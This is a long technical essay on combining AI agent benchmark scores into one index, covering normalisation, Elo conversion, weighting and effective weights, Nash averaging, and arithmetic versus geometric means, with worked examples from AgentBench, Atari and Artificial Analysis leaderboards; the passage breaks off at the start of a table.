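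Whether the unit is the pool's average or its spread can matter as much as which pool is used. For AgentBench's eight commercial models, calculated from the published results, Web Shopping has an average of 58.8 and a standard deviation of 4.3, while the puzzles have an average of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 4.6. Dividing by the average makes a puzzle point worth 6.9 shopping points, but z-scores make it worth slightly less than one. The shopping scores were high but close together, so dividing by the average discounts shopping as an easy task, while z-scores give its small differences more weight. The ranking also changes slightly, with claude-2 ahead of claude under min-max scaling and z-scores but behind it when scores are divided by the eight models' averages.

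Percentile ranks keep extreme agents from distorting the scale. *Herculean* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, ranks 30 combinations of agent design and language model on each measure and averages the percentile ranks. This puts investment returns and auditing accuracy on one scale and prevents a single huge return from dominating the average. However, a narrow lead counts as much as a wide one, and the ranks still depend on which 30 combinations were tested.

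### Human players as the yardstick

For years, the standard test of agents that learn by trial and error was a set of 57 Atari video games. Their scores are wildly different in size, so researchers rescaled them with two anchors, an agent that presses buttons at random and a human player:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play gets 0 and the human gets 1, or 100 per cent. The anchors don't depend on the other agents in the comparison, and the result is easy to explain. The table of results in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the paper that introduced the agent MuZero, also shows how badly the units can fit together. These are three of its rows, with game scores rounded:

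| Game | Random play | Human | MuZero | MuZero, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 222 | 742 | 143,972 | 27,664.9% |
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 741,813 | 10,747.5% |
| Bank Heist | 14 | 753 | 1,279 | 171.2% |

In an average over 57 games, Assault adds 485 percentage points and Bank Heist adds 3. The scale assumes that the gap between random and human play is an equally meaningful unit in every game, but the size of that gap depends on how well the human happened to play and how far above the human's score the game lets an agent go. For Skiing, *Agent57* (2020) reports scores of −17,098.1 for random play, −4,336.9 for the human and −3,272 for a perfect run, so even a perfect agent would get only 108 per cent.

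One response was to cap each game's score at 100 per cent, the human level. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists the mean with and without the cap. MuZero has the higher uncapped mean, 4,998 per cent against Agent57's 4,766, but with the cap it gets 87 per cent and Agent57 gets 100. Agent57 beat the human in all 57 games. MuZero had very high scores in some games but beat the human in only 51, and in Venture it did no better than random play.

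The cap suited the goal of reaching human level in every game, but it stopped being informative once agents reached that goal. The 2022 paper's agent, MEME, also has a capped mean of 100. Its main advance was speed, since it needed on average 63 times less play to pass the human score in each game. Capped final scores don't reflect this speed or the difference between the two agents' uncapped means of 4,087 and 4,766.

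### The mean, the median and the middle half

Another response was to keep the human-normalised scores and replace the mean with the median, the score of the middle game. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, argued that both were poor summaries. A few games could dominate the mean. Two of the agents they examined, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, scored more than 50 times the human level on the game James Bond. The median could stay the same even if an agent scored zero on nearly half the games.

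They recommended the interquartile mean, or IQM. It pools the runs from all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Suppose an agent has eight results:

0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.6, 3, 50

The mean is 7.28, the median is 1.1 and the interquartile mean (IQM) is (0.8 + 1.0 + 1.2 + 1.6) / 4 = 1.15. If the three lowest results all fall to zero, the mean falls only slightly, to 7.10, the median stays at 1.1 and the IQM drops to 0.95.

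The IQM also needs fewer runs than the median. This mattered because five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games took over 1,000 days on a graphics processor, and most researchers used only 3 to 10 runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues ran several learning methods 100 times on each of 26 games, then drew smaller samples from these runs to see what a researcher with less computing power would have found. A reasonably precise median needed 50 to 100 runs per game. For a method called SPR, the expected median from 3 runs differed by 0.05 from the one from 100 runs, while the IQM differed by only 0.006. An error of 0.05 is large because SPR's average improvement over one rival method was 0.08.

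The choice of summary can still change which agent ranks higher. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports results for several agents on 56 Atari games, with three runs per game. R2D2 has a higher mean score than PPO (6.31 against 4.47) but a lower interquartile mean (1.55 against 1.90), because its highest scores were higher while PPO did better in the middle of the range. The 95 per cent intervals don't overlap in either comparison, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the differences.

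The IQM is now common, and *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses it because games such as Breakout, Boxing and Krull would inflate the mean. But the IQM discards the worst quarter of the results as well as the best quarter. It would stay the same if every result in the worst quarter were zero, so it would be a bad guide for anyone worried about occasional complete failure. Agarwal and colleagues suggest also reporting the optimality gap, the average amount by which runs fall short of a target such as 1. With a target of 1, this gap equals one minus the capped mean, as long as no run scores below random play.

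Changing how scores are scaled can also prevent outliers. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, researchers had divided scores by those of the learning algorithm PPO, so a few games where PPO did poorly could dominate the mean. Agarwal and colleagues recommend min-max scaling with estimates of each game's lowest and highest possible scores. These limits depend only on the game, so unlike the limits in TML-bench, they don't change when another agent is added.

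### Converting Elo ratings

Elo ratings are harder to combine with percentages because they have no natural zero or maximum. Artificial Analysis has this problem with its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations on a scale from 0 to 100. Eight of them produce percentages of some kind. The ninth, AA-Briefcase, has 91 office tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a presentation from many company files. Language models compare pairs of submissions for the quality of their analysis and presentation, and also check each submission against a list of requirements. Artificial Analysis turns the checklist results into imaginary head-to-head matches and combines these with the real comparisons into a single Elo rating.

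It converts that rating with a fixed range:

scaled score = clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

Clamping changes any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, so a rating of 500 or less scores 0 and a rating of 2500 or more scores 1. The ratings also need a fixed reference point, because adding 300 to every rating would leave all the expected results unchanged. Artificial Analysis fixes the rating of GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000.

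AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15 per cent, so the scaled score contributes up to 15 index points. An extra 100 Elo points add 100 / 2000 × 15 = 0.75 index points. Except for the anchor, the ratings below come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard in early December 2026. The other columns show the formula's results for each rating.

| Model and effort setting | Elo | Scaled score | Index points |
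|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max), 1st | 1811 | 0.656 | 9.83 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), 3rd | 1781 | 0.641 | 9.61 |
| Claude Opus 5 (max), 15th | 1653 | 0.577 | 8.65 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium), the anchor | 1000 | 0.250 | 3.75 |

The first and fifteenth places are only about 1.2 index points apart, but the differences are larger further down the field. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was about 720 Elo points above Gemini 3.5 Flash when AA-Briefcase came out in June. That gap would be worth 5.4 index points under the present formula.

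The formula assumes that 100 Elo points are worth the same at every level, and that they are worth as much as five percentage points on an evaluation with the same weight, such as the coding test FrontierCode 2.0. Under the usual Elo formula, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons. The data do not establish that this is equal to five percentage points of coding success. The equivalence comes from the choice of a 2000-point Elo range, whose width is in effect a second weight. With a range of 1000, the same lead would add 1.5 index points.

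### What clamping and freezing hide

Clamping limits how much one evaluation can change the total. A model can gain at most 15 points from AA-Briefcase, and a poor result there can't take away points it earned elsewhere. Clamping also removes differences beyond the limits, so models rated 450 and 200 both get zero. The upper limit has no effect yet, because the leader's rating is 689 points below the ceiling of 2500. A model at that ceiling would be expected to beat the leader about 98 times in 100.

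The other weakness of Elo ratings is that they depend on the pool of models being compared. Each new model brings new comparisons, which can shift the ratings of models already listed. Artificial Analysis therefore uses the rating each model had when it joined the index, which protects older models' totals from these shifts, as AgentBench's frozen weights do.

But frozen ratings come from different dates. Suppose a model joins at 1700 and later comparisons lower its live rating to 1660. It still gets 9.0 points on the index instead of 8.7. A newer model that joins at 1680 gets 8.85, so it ranks below the first model on the index even though its live rating is higher. Raschka (2026), who lists index totals in an online gallery of language models, warns that a total rebuilt from the published results can differ from the official one for this reason. He copies the official totals instead of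 recalculating them.

Fixed reference points can also change. Artificial Analysis says it may change the AA-Briefcase range as models improve, and its other Elo-based test of office work, GDPval-AA, shows how quickly an anchor can stop being useful. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance on that test at 1000, and Claude Fable 5 led with 1818. A lead of 818 points implies that the model wins more than 99 per cent of comparisons with the human work, so more of these comparisons would do little to show which of two leading models is better. By October, Artificial Analysis had replaced the human anchor with a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, set at 1600, and had removed the test from the index.

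Changes to the rating method can also affect the overall order. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) improved how it samples comparisons and re-anchored the ratings on both tests to make them more stable as models join. It later changed the statistical model behind the ratings to allow for differences in the quality of the judges, and reports that this shifted the ratings but largely preserved the order of the models. Unlike a ranking on one test, a weighted index depends on the sizes of the gaps between ratings, so a shift in the ratings can change the overall order even when the order on the test stays the same.

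### Choosing a scale

Success rates can usually stay as percentages, with a correction on tasks where guessing can raise the score. Partial-credit rewards with a clear maximum can also be percentages, but not in the same column as success rates.

Scores without a maximum need two anchors from outside the pool. For games, random play and a competent human are suitable anchors. For prediction errors and optimisation problems, a simple baseline and the best known result are more practical. *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark of 18 tasks for innovative agents, used a similar method for three competitions that had only ranked their entrants. It built a logarithmic scale from the best and worst scores on the public leaderboards, which can score any new valid solution. If results run far past the upper anchor, capping them there is right when reaching the anchor is the goal. When higher scores still matter,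 it is better to use the IQM and report the number of failed environments with it.

Min-max scaling and z-scores suit a finished study with a fixed list of agents and no natural anchors. Z-scores are usually safer because they depend on the whole pool rather than just the highest and lowest scores. A live leaderboard that uses either method should calculate the reference values once, publish them and keep them fixed until an announced revision.

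Elo ratings need a fixed range, and readers need to know the anchor, the range and the date of each frozen rating. Without the date, they can't tell whether two models' points come from the same set of comparisons.

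## Setting the weights and seeing what they do

Once the scores share a scale, whoever builds the index has to decide how much each one counts. A weighted average multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results, with weights that sum to 1. The ratio of two weights determines how many points on one task make up for a point lost on the other. If a database test has a weight of 0.6 and a web shopping test has 0.2, one point gained on the database test makes up for three points lost on the web shopping test. Equal weights treat a point on any task as worth the same, and that choice needs as much justification as any other.

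### Equal weights, counted in different ways

"Equal" can mean that every task counts the same, or every environment, or every category of environments. AgentBench's environments have between 20 and 300 tasks each, so the first two readings differ a lot. An average over tasks gives the Database environment 27 per cent of the weight and the card game under 2 per cent, while an average over environments gives each of them 12.5 per cent. These are the top five models under both, calculated from the published scores:

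| Model | Equal per environment | Equal per task |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4 | 49.1 | 44.1 |
| claude-2 | 33.3 | 30.7 |
| claude | 32.3 | 30.7 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 29.9 | 34.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 23.6 | 28.8 |

gpt-3.5-turbo moves from fourth place to second. It has the best Database score of all, and the two environments where both Claude models beat it most clearly, the card game and the household chores, have only 70 of the 1,091 tasks. It also comes second if Web Browsing has 100 tasks, as in the conference version of the paper.

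Counting tasks equally makes sense when the tasks are a fair sample of the work someone wants done. Often they aren't, because designers write more of the tasks that are easy to write and grade. Counting environments equally avoids that problem but makes the result depend heavily on environments with few tasks. Going from 0 to 100 on a single card game raises the per-environment average by 0.6 points, while doing the same on a single database task raises it by 0.04.

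### Importance, difficulty and precision

Unequal weights are easiest to justify when the intended use is known. Artificial Analysis publishes six indexes for professional fields and, according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, weights each capability by how often it appears in real tasks in that field. The frequency estimates draw on a classification of work activities in the style of O*NET, the US occupational database. AutomationBench-AA, a test of routine work across business software, gets 35 per cent of the weight in the strategy and operations index, 10 per cent in the finance index and 5 per cent in the legal index.

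How much the weights affect the rankings depends on how uneven each agent's scores are across tasks. Claude Fable 5 led all six indexes when they came out, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, but the order of the models below the top few changed from field to field. GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model in five fields and DeepSeek V4 Pro in the sixth.

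Frequency is only a rough guide to importance. The legal index gives 30 per cent of the weight to legal knowledge and 15 per cent to not making things up, yet one invented precedent in a court filing could harm a law firm more than many gaps in the agent's knowledge. A firm that thinks so should give more weight to not making things up.

AgentBench's reciprocal averages weight tasks by difficulty. A blunter method is to drop a test once the leading models have nearly solved it, which sets its weight to zero. For its Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, infers each benchmark's difficulty statistically from the results of models tested on several of them, rather than setting it by hand. It treats performance on harder benchmarks as more informative about general capability. That is a good reason to weight by difficulty in a capability index, but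 a weaker one for a buyer, whose everyday work may be easy.

Weighting by precision means giving more weight to scores with less random error, usually one over the squared standard error. If several tests measured the same quantity, this would give the least noisy average. For a success rate p on n tasks, the squared standard error is p × (1 − p) / n, so tests with similar success rates get weights in proportion to their number of tasks. This has the same effect as the per-task average, including its bias towards whatever is easy to test. The formula also gives more weight to tests that are nearly solved. A test with a success rate of 98 per cent would get about 13 times the weight of an equally long test at 50 per cent, although it almost no longer distinguishes between the agents. Because different environments test different skills, it is better to make a short test more precise by adding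 tasks than to cut its weight.

### The weights on two current leaderboards

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives equal weight to each category and unequal weights to the evaluations within it. The table below lists the weights in the current version, 5.0.1, from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The last column, calculated from the task counts, is the weight each evaluation would have if every task counted equally.

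| Category (25% each) | Evaluation | What the model does | Tasks | Weight | Weight if equal per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long office projects | 91 | 15% | 1.8% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 657 | 5% | 12.7% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 100 | 5% | 1.9% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% | 2.6% |
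| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through typed commands | 66 | 10% | 1.3% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific work through typed commands | 70 | 15% | 1.4% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% | 0.8% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions | 3,000 | 15% | 58.2% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Difficult exam questions | 1,000 | 10% | 19.4% |

AA-Omniscience counts as two components, with 10 per cent of the weight on accuracy and 5 per cent on not inventing answers. If every task had equal weight, factual questions would account for more than half the index, so some correction is clearly needed, though its size is a matter of judgement.

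Artificial Analysis changed that judgement several times in 2026:

| Version | Introduced | Agents | Coding | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4.1 | June | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% |
| 4.2 and 4.3 | September | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 5.0 | October | 25% (renamed Knowledge Work) | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Artificial Analysis attributed its June changes to a shift towards agentic work, and removed an instruction-following test that no longer separated the leading models. In September, it wanted more realistic tasks and more private test sets, which developers can't train on. It raised the combined weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20 per cent to 40 in version 4.2, and to 45 in version 4.3. The share reached 60 per cent in version 5.0, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report.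 So part of a test's weight now reflects how hard the test is to game, rather than how much the skill matters.

Category names are a poor guide to what an index weights. The agents category fell from 34 to 25 per cent, but Coding and Science also contain agent tests. Across all categories, evaluations in which the model works through a task over many steps with tools make up 50 per cent of the index in version 4.1, 40 per cent in 4.2 and 4.3, and 60 per cent in 5.0.

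The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL, tests how well models call outside tools. In version 4, EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the benchmark, gives the formula as

overall = 0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × hallucination

The agentic part covers web search and memory, and the multi-turn part covers longer exchanges. "Live" calls use functions contributed by users, "non-live" calls use functions curated by experts, and the hallucination part checks whether the model avoids calling a function when none of those available fits. The guide gives no reason for the shares, but the formula may weight the parts by difficulty, in round numbers. That would fit the results in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, where Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that leading models excelled at single-turn calls while memory, dynamic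 decision-making and long-horizon reasoning remained open problems.

The choice of weights makes a large difference to the overall score in a small trial run in the guide. The model qwen-plus answered ten questions in each of 21 scored subsets. It scored 0.358 on the agentic part, 0.375 on multi-turn, 0.85 each on live and non-live calls, and 0.95 on hallucination. Its overall score is 0.521 under the official formula, 0.629 if each question counts equally, and 0.677 if the five parts count equally.

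The parts also have their own weights. One of the four components of the non-live score is the average of the scores for simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript. In this run, a basic web-search question therefore counted 12 times as much as a simple Python question.

### What a new version does to old scores

Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 when Artificial Analysis (2026) listed it on 9 June. Its score fell to 60 a week later under version 4.1, and to 50 in September under version 4.3. The January revision changed the scale even more. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported a top score of 50, compared with 73 under the previous version. If these totals were put on one chart without version labels, readers would wrongly conclude that AI had got worse.

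Subtracting scores within each version doesn't fully solve the problem, because the gaps change too. According to IT之家, the leader was ahead of the best open-weight model by 3 points under version 4.3 and 12 under version 5.0. The report counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model, although its developer had not yet released its weights. Counting only open-weight models already released, the gap was 26 points. The new version changed both the tests and their weights in the overall score, so the wider gap can't be attributed to either change alone.

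Rankings can change even when the category weights stay the same. Version 4.2 ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second. Version 4.3 replaced two agent tests with harder or broader ones at the same weights, and the two models tied at 53. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra came first on both new tests, scoring 59 per cent to Fable's 52 on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

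Smaller revisions change scores less, but the changes can still exceed the gap between neighbouring models. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated one benchmark and replaced the models that grade three others. Most scores moved by less than a point, though one rose by 2.7 points.

A fixed index becomes less useful as models solve its tests, but revising it makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Artificial Analysis says it deliberately held back updates during the major model launches of 2026, then brought some forward because models were improving so quickly. For comparisons over several years, it now has a separate Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which uses a statistical model to put older and newer models on one scale. In his gallery, Raschka (2026) keeps each version's scores in separate fields and lists "N/A" for a model without a version 5.0 total, even if it had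 one under 4.3.2.

### Stated weight and effective weight

A test with a weight of 15 per cent usually doesn't account for 15 per cent of the result, though readers tend to assume it does. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) shows why, using the example of a dean who rates staff by the plain average of their scores for publications, teaching and administration. If publication scores have a variance of 7, the other two each have a variance of 1, and none of the three are correlated, publications account for seven ninths of the variance in the overall ratings. Because staff differ most in publications, their ranking will depend mostly on publications, even if the dean didn't intend that.

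Psychologists who study testing have had a measure of this since the 1960s, the effective weight. If x is an agent's score on one test, w is the test's stated weight and y is the overall score, then

effective weight = cov(w × x, y) / var(y)

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together across agents, and var is the variance. The same formula can be written as

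effective weight = w × (standard deviation of x / standard deviation of y) × correlation of x with y

A test therefore has more influence if its stated weight is larger, if agents' scores on it vary more, or if those scores agree more closely with the overall ranking. The tests' effective weights add up to 1.

AgentBench shows how far the two kinds of weight can differ. After its normalisation, every environment averages 1 across the 27 models and has a stated weight of one eighth. The spread still varies a great deal. These figures are calculated from the published scores:

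| Environment | Standard deviation after normalisation | Correlation with overall score | Stated weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House-Holding | 1.50 | 0.93 | 12.5% | 19% |
| Digital Card Game | 1.56 | 0.88 | 12.5% | 19% |
| Lateral Thinking Puzzles | 1.32 | 0.84 | 12.5% | 15% |
| Knowledge Graph | 1.16 | 0.91 | 12.5% | 15% |
| Operating System | 0.86 | 0.83 | 12.5% | 10% |
| Database | 0.69 | 0.88 | 12.5% | 8% |
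| Web Shopping | 0.77 | 0.76 | 12.5% | 8% |
| Web Browsing | 0.64 | 0.57 | 12.5% | 5% |

The 20 card game tasks influence the overall score more than twice as much as the 300 database tasks do. Web Shopping, which the AgentBench team feared would overshadow the rest, has one of the smallest effective weights.

Effective weights also depend on which agents are in the table. Among the eight commercial models alone, with the same formula and frozen averages, the card game accounts for 27 per cent of the variation. Web Shopping accounts for less than 1 per cent, because these models' shopping scores were so close together.

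The same thing happens on the current Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra scored six points more than GPT-5.6 Sol under version 4.3. About a third of that lead comes from one of the smallest components, which measures how often a model avoids inventing answers and has a weight of 5 per cent, because Astra's hallucination rate was 51 per cent and Sol's was 92 per cent. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a weight of 10 per cent, and Astra's lead of 19.2 percentage points there adds 1.9 points to the index. AA-Briefcase has the largest weight, 15 per cent, but Astra's lead of about 90 Elo points adds only 0.7 points under the current conversion.

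Paruolo and colleagues object that effective weights can be negative, which makes them hard to read as shares, and that they capture only straight-line relationships. They propose using Pearson's correlation ratio instead, which is the fraction of the variance in the overall score that would disappear, on average, if one test's score could be held fixed. It can capture curved relationships, but the values for correlated tests can add up to more than 1. In the 2008 university ranking from the Times Higher Education Supplement, reviews by recruiters had half the stated weight of the ratio of teachers to students (10 per cent against 20 per cent) but well over twice the importance (a correlation ratio of 0.54 against 0.20). An agent leaderboard with a few dozen entries rarely has enough data to estimate curves, so the covariance formula is probably good enough.

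An index builder could try to choose stated weights that produce the intended influence. Paruolo and colleagues derive a formula for this, but find that for most of the indexes they studied, correlations between the indicators make it impossible without giving some indicator a negative weight. If a test in an agent index had a negative weight, an agent would lose points for doing better on it.

The stated and effective weights may not need to match. A test on which every agent does equally well has no effective weight, which is the right result if the purpose is to choose among those agents. Increasing its influence would mostly magnify chance differences, as z-scores can. The stated weight still shows a developer how much an improvement on a test would raise the overall score, while the effective weight helps explain why these agents are ranked in this order. A leaderboard could publish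 both, and computing the effective weight takes one line of code.

### Counting one skill twice

The dean has a similar problem when two indicators are correlated. Suppose all three have the same variance, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. With equal stated weights, publications have an effective weight of 23 per cent and the other two have 39 per cent each. Standardising the scores doesn't help, because it doesn't change the correlation.

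In a benchmark, overlap often comes from near-duplicate tests. On the database, the web shop and the card game, the three invented agents from the first section score 60, 50 and 40 per cent (A), 40, 80 and 50 per cent (B), and 20, 55 and 70 per cent (C), so B has the highest plain average. If the designer adds two more database tests on which the agents score the same as on the first, A takes the lead. The added tests have the same effect as the 60 per cent weight for databases in the first section, but the designer didn't have to state or defend that weight.

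Real duplicates are harder to spot. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science both have the model work through typed commands, and together they make up 25 per cent of the Intelligence Index, in two different categories. They may test quite different knowledge, or the index may count skill with the terminal twice. A high correlation between the two tests wouldn't show that they measure the same skill, because strong models tend to do well on everything. In AgentBench, scores on household chores and knowledge-graph queries both have correlations above 0.9 with the overall score, though the two tasks clearly require different skills.

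### Nash averaging

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi and colleagues, 2018) proposes Nash averaging, a method that makes duplicates harmless without having to identify them. The weights come from a game between two players. One picks an agent and the other picks a test, without knowing each other's choice. The first player wins the agent's score on that test, and the second loses the same amount. Both may choose at random, with whatever probabilities they like. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. The second player's probabilities at that equilibrium are the weights of the tests.

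For the three invented agents, the second player picks the database with probability 3/7, the card game with probability 4/7 and the web shop never. The weighted scores are

- A: 60 × 3/7 + 40 × 4/7 = 48.6
- B: 40 × 3/7 + 50 × 4/7 = 45.7
- C: 20 × 3/7 + 70 × 4/7 = 48.6

Adding two copies of the database test changes none of these ratings. The second player gains nothing from having three identical options, so the three identical tests together still get 3/7. Many equilibria now divide this share differently, and Nash averaging takes the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most even spread, which gives each of the three 1/7. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proves that there is always exactly one highest-entropy equilibrium.

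Nash averaging also works for agents that compete directly, and adding a copy of an agent doesn't change the ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, so every agent averages zero. When a second copy of C is added, a plain average rates B at 1.15 and A at −1.15, because B now beats two opponents. Nash averaging still rates all the agents equally.

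*Deviation Ratings* (2025) presents this property as an advantage because evaluators can include all their data without curating it. This is useful for collections with hundreds of overlapping tests. In the small example, though, agent B had the best plain average and now comes last, because the web shop, its best test, has no weight. The second player is an adversary who avoids tests that the agents do well on. A company that runs a web shop has no reason to accept those weights.

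The method also still requires choosing a scale. Adding 20 points to every agent's database score would not change the order under a plain average, but it would make all three agents tie at 56.7 in the Nash game. A correction for guessing or a different definition of zero could have a similar effect on a real leaderboard.

Duplicates may also be there for a good reason. If three quarters of a firm's requests are database queries, a test set with many similar queries represents its work correctly, and a method that ignores repetition loses that information. In practice, duplicates are also never exact copies, and when two differ by a point or two, the equilibrium may drop one entirely. The top rating can't move by more than the largest difference between the copies, but the weights can jump, which makes them hard to explain to readers. Balduzzi and colleagues mention a more stable approximation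 to the equilibrium, but it is not immune to copies.

The guarantee also fails outside two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and can each swerve or go straight. In the most even equilibrium of the original game, both swerve with probability 11/12, and the two actions have the same rating. If "straight" is listed twice, a driver who always goes straight can split that choice between the copies, which counts as extra entropy. The method then selects an equilibrium where one driver goes straight and the other swerves. For the driver who goes straight, "straight" is rated 1 and "swerve" 0. The paper proposes another way of selecting an equilibrium, which keeps the ratings equal in this example.

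For a leaderboard with ten or so tests, grouping similar ones by hand is easier to defend. BFCL averages its scores for simple calls in three programming languages and counts the result as one component, so adding a fourth language wouldn't give simple calls more weight. Someone still has to decide which tests belong together, but readers can see that decision and disagree with it.

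## Deciding whether success in one task can offset failure in another

Letting a high score in one environment offset a low score in another is called compensation. In a weighted average, the weights fix how many points in one environment make up for a point lost in another, and that number stays the same however low the agent's worst score is. Other aggregation rules allow less compensation, and some allow none.

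### Four ways to combine two scores

Suppose four invented agents each attempt 100 database tasks and 100 shopping tasks.

| Agent | Database (%) | Shopping (%) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 20 | 60.0 | 44.7 | 33.3 | 20 |
| Q | 80 | 36 | 58.0 | 53.7 | 49.7 | 36 |
| R | 60 | 46 | 53.0 | 52.5 | 52.1 | 46 |
| S | 50 | 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50 |

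The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of the n scores. The harmonic mean is n divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall). The minimum is the worst score. Each agent comes first under one of the four rules.

All four belong to one family, the power means:

M_p = ((x_1^p + … + x_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

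The power mean with exponent p is the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p approaches −∞. The lower p is, the less a high score can offset a low one. For small changes, one point in an agent's weaker environment is worth (higher score / lower score)^(1 − p) points in its stronger one. For agent P, one shopping point is worth 1 database point under the arithmetic mean, 5 under the geometric mean and 25 under the harmonic mean. Under the minimum, no database gain can make up for a lost shopping point.

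The right rule depends on whether the tasks are separate jobs or steps in the same job. If they are separate jobs, P completes 120 of the 200, more than any other agent, and the arithmetic mean ranks the agents correctly. If every job instead needs a database step followed by a shopping step, and success on one step is independent of success on the other, the share of jobs finished is the product of the two rates. That share is 20 per cent for P, 28.8 for Q, 27.6 for R and 25 for S, and the geometric mean ranks the agents in the same order.

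### The case for the geometric mean

Computer engineers argued over the same choice in the 1980s, when they wanted one figure for a machine's speed on several programs. They commonly divided each result by a reference machine's result and averaged the ratios. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions and that the geometric mean should replace it. One of their examples gives the running times of three processors on two programs. The last three columns show the arithmetic means of the ratios, calculated from those times.

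| Processor | Program 1 | Program 2 | Average relative to X | Average relative to Y | Average relative to Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Y | 10 | 80 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 2.13 |
| Z | 40 | 20 | 1.25 | 2.13 | 1.00 |

Lower is better, so each processor looks fastest when it is the reference. The geometric mean rates all three equal, whichever one is the reference. The reason takes one line of algebra. An agent's geometric mean is

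G = (x_1 × x_2 × … × x_n)^(1/n)

Multiplying every agent's score in the first environment by k changes each agent's geometric mean from G to (k × x_1 × x_2 × … × x_n)^(1/n) = k^(1/n) × G. Every agent's overall score changes by the same factor, so the ranking and the ratios between agents stay the same.

With a geometric mean, AgentBench's ranking would not depend on which models are in the reference pool. Dividing each column by the average of the 27 models only divides every model's geometric mean by 11.8. Using the averages of the eight commercial models instead would change that constant but not the ranking. A benchmark builder who wants unequal weights can still apply them as exponents on the task scores.

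The geometric mean also determines how much a gain in one task offsets a loss in another, though, because it gives equal percentage changes equal value. The model text-davinci-002 scored 0.5 in the puzzles and 16.0 in the household tasks. Doubling its puzzle score would require solving about a quarter of one more puzzle and would raise its geometric mean by 9 per cent. To get the same gain from the household tasks, it would have to complete eight more of the 50.

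### "Consistently wrong"

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean was consistent but "consistently wrong". Smith judged a summary by whether it tracked the total time a machine needs for the work. Fleming and Wallace weighted their two programs 0.6 and 0.4. For someone who runs the programs in that mix, the average times are 28 for processor X, 38 for Y and 32 for Z, so Y is the slowest. The weighted geometric means are 26.4, 23.0 and 30.3, so Y appears to be the fastest.

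Smith advised adding up first and normalising afterwards, which for rates means using the harmonic mean. One of Smith's computers does 100 million operations in 1 second on one program and another 100 million in 1,000 seconds on a second. Its rates are 100 and 0.1 million operations per second, with an arithmetic mean of about 50. But it did 200 million operations in 1,001 seconds, or 0.2 million per second, which is the harmonic mean. The same reasoning applies to an agent's tasks per hour or tasks per dollar.

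For success rates, the matching total is the number of tasks completed. The arithmetic mean tracks this number, but the geometric mean ranks Q above P even though P completes four more tasks. Smith's objection is convincing wherever such a total exists. It is less convincing for a table like AgentBench's, where the sum of damage to fish, F1 on a knowledge graph and progress through riddles has no clear meaning. The geometric mean has a real advantage there because its rankings don't depend on arbitrary units.

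### The problem of zeros

These are the geometric means of the eight commercial models, calculated from the scores in *AgentBench*:

| Model | Published overall score | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
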